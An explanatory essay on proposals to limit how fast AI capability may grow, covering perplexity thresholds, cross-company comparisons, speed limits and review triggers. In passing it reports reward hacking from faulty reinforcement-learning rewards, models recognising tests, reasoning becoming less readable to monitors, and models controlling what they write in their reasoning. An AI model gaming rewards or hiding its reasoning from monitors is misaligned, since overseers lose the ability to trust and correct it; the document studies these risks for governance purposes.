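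Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in an essay on November 30. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. They set out two principles. One is that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The other is that a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

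Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's leaders have said roughly what would end a pause, but very little about what would trigger one or who would settle disputes.

Even that rough answer may not work. In a comment on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a milestone that required such evidence would turn the first limit into an indefinite halt. Companies that had invested in the next model would then have a strong incentive to accept a weaker milestone.

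### How soon models would reach a limit

The time available depends on how fast loss is falling. METR's Cotra and Denain calculated a recent rate of 0.156 a year, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. At that rate, OpenAI would go from the internal model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four, which would be between February and March 2027. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would take 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68.

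If later limits were 0.03 apart, about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model, OpenAI would reach a new one every 70 days instead of every 16 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks, and inventing a better way to monitor models would presumably take longer. Developers would therefore spend much of their time stopped at a limit. The rule is meant to make them stop, but stopping for so much of the time would make it hard to follow.

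The fast rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong poster gw (2026) thinks public information already explains most of the jump. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once to a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, and had plenty of unused computing power for later models. Because a company can only catch up once, loss would then fall more slowly again.

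That seems likely to explain part of OpenAI's acceleration, but Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster. It fell by 0.034 in the two years from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to an unreleased model of November 2026. That is roughly 2.4 times as fast, well below OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration. Toby Ord has also worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

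### Comparing one company's score with another's

Per-token perplexity can't be used to set a common limit, because it isn't comparable across models that split text into tokens differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model understands the text no better.

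Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. A rule against loss per token below 0.7 would stop the second company but not the first.

Comparing scores directly between Anthropic's scale and OpenAI's could be badly misleading. Anthropic's graph starts with Claude 1 at 0.313 in March 2023. On OpenAI's scale, that score would put Claude 1 far beyond anything OpenAI has built.

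Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They are right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example a score of 0.2. Manheim's complaint was partly that OpenAI had left others to explain why a fair rule would need an adjustment.

Choosing the text is harder, because every company would have to test on the same text and no model could have seen it in training. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to share with Anthropic. An outside evaluator could keep a secret sample and run every company's models on it. Until one does, the useful comparison is between models from the same company, as Mowshowitz suggests. Comparisons within OpenAI's series may also be unreliable, though to a lesser degree, because the company changed its tokenizer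 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

On December 4 Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's figures in return, and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

The first drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the capability index rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less on the index, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5, 机器之心 reports.

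Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It predicts the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (range 35% to 75%) didn't require lower perplexity.

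Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap made post-training the only way to make progress. Companies would then move staff and chips into post-training, so the slowdown would probably be smaller. Ivanov adds, reasonably, that halving the pace may still be worth doing.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can easily game pretraining loss. They normally shrink the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could shrink them less. They could also add other training objectives, or use a kind of model for which perplexity means something different. None of these changes has to make the model worse after reinforcement learning. Customers don't choose models by pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse, whereas to get a worse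 capability score it would have to spoil its product or lie. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity no matter how capable it was.

Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always have the better perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 51% always ranks the right answer first, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. A model that gives 99% to nine correct tokens in ten, but gives the tenth 30% and ranks a wrong answer above it, has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.13.

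Manheim, who is otherwise critical of the proposal, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, at least if nobody sabotages it. Evaluators inside a company could look for sabotage in the training code. They would find it harder to detect sabotage in an unusual design choice that raised the loss but had a defensible engineering reason.

The third drawback, and the most important for safety, is that if pretraining stops at a limit, companies will seek gains from heavy reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a faulty reward in just one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing the task as intended. The company has traced some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty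 environments.

Kaplan supports this with audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 in Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 in Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested. The audits also compare base models of different strengths, so they don't test the case people worry about, which is what happens when a company applies much more reinforcement learning to a weak base model.

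OpenAI's worry about stronger pretraining is real too. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning gets less information. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models get stronger as well. Neither company has shown which risk is greater, so a rule that limited only one of the two stages could limit the less risky one.

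Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- capability scores after all training is finished;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of the work people still take part in.

Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so the two proposals may end up close together.

Stein-Perlman's broader objection applies to both. While companies wait at a limit, their researchers keep finding better methods, and if a rival steals those methods, the pause may be over. Kaplan shares part of this concern, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions it. A series of capability limits handles stored-up progress better than a fixed wait, because the next limit stays at the same level however much the methods improve. But a company with a year of unused ideas could get from each limit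 to the next in days.

### Speed limits and reports of generation time

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a monthly limit on capability gains as one possible restriction. Such a limit would prevent growth from having a vertical asymptote, even if generation times shrank toward zero. If capability may grow by at most a factor of g each month, then after t months it is at most g^t times its starting level, which is finite on every date.

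Unlike a minimum generation time, a monthly limit also controls the size of the jumps. In the earlier example, four models, 30 days apart, multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. If capability could only double each month, the last jump would take eight months, and all four jumps would take 15 months instead of four months.

Actual progress is too uneven to fit such a rule neatly. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 on its capability index in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. A limit of four points a month would have allowed a rise of 12 points over those three months, more than the actual 10.5, but it would have forbidden the September model, which scored six points higher than August's. Averaging over a quarter would fix that, but it would also let a company use the whole quarter's allowance in one jump. A company that exceeded the limit could still comply by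 keeping the new model out of use until the limit rose to that model's score.

Ord's suggestion that leading developers report their generation times is much less demanding. Reporting doesn't stop anything, but it gives early notice that generations are getting shorter, which they must do for there to be an asymptote. If a company reported generations of 90, 60 and 40 days, and each later one were also a third shorter than the last, the total would never exceed 270 days, and 190 of them would already have passed. Three generations aren't enough to show that the pattern will continue, but they would be a good reason to ask the company about its plans that week rather than at the next quarterly review.

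Dates are also easier to check than capability, if everyone agrees which events to date. A company that updates one model continuously has no generations in the ordinary sense, so it would have to report how long each of its loops takes, such as how often its researchers get an improved checkpoint. Anthropic has started to publish other signs of pace, including how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

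### A year of improvement with no new run

A test case shows which rules would trigger when a model improves without a new generation. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, reaching a log-perplexity of 0.75. It then spends a year on reinforcement learning, adding 2 × 10^24 operations a month, and uses the model only internally. The model gains two points a month on the capability index. This pace is realistic, since OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss.

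| Trigger | Example of a rule | What happens during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Review after every pretraining run | Doesn't fire |
| Pretraining loss | Stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 | Doesn't fire |
| Training compute | Extra duties above 10^26 operations | Doesn't fire; the total reaches 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Effective compute | Test after every fourfold rise | Fires only if somebody converts the gains into compute |
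| Calendar | Review every six months | Fires in months 6 and 12 |
| Measured capability | Stop after every 10 points | Fires in months 5 and 10 |
| Speed limit | At most 3 points a month | Doesn't fire |

Only limits based on the calendar or on measured capability are sure to trigger a review. They look equally good here because progress is steady. If the model gained four points a month instead, it would exceed the speed limit immediately and reach a capability limit every two and a half months. Calendar reviews would still be six months apart, with 24 points of progress between them.

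Training compute used to be a better guide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up pretraining takes huge amounts of scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that scaling laws let them roughly predict what a run will produce. But according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 as their threshold. Anthropic has asked for 10^25, which would cover the model in the test case from the start. But the model would already be over that threshold, so crossing it couldn't signal a later change in the model.

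Limits based on measured capability perform best in the test, as long as the measurement works. METR's evaluators report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that measurement is getting harder for the skills that matter most to an intelligence explosion. If a benchmark runs out of hard questions in month 7, it won't trigger the stop due in month 10, and the developer can truthfully report no measured progress. A calendar-based limit would still require a review in month 12. A sensible rule would therefore require a review after a ten-point gain or six months, whichever comes first, and give reviewers access to internal models.

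Stein-Perlman prefers to cap the computing power that companies use to improve capability, which avoids having to measure capability itself. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a cap should cover. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, so there is no dispute over what counts. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their chips for safety work and outsiders can keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

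A cap of this kind would apply to the reinforcement learning in the test case, which most of the triggers don't cover. If halving the computing halved the pace, each ten-point step would take ten months instead of five. But nobody would have to stop at the end of a step unless a separate rule required it.
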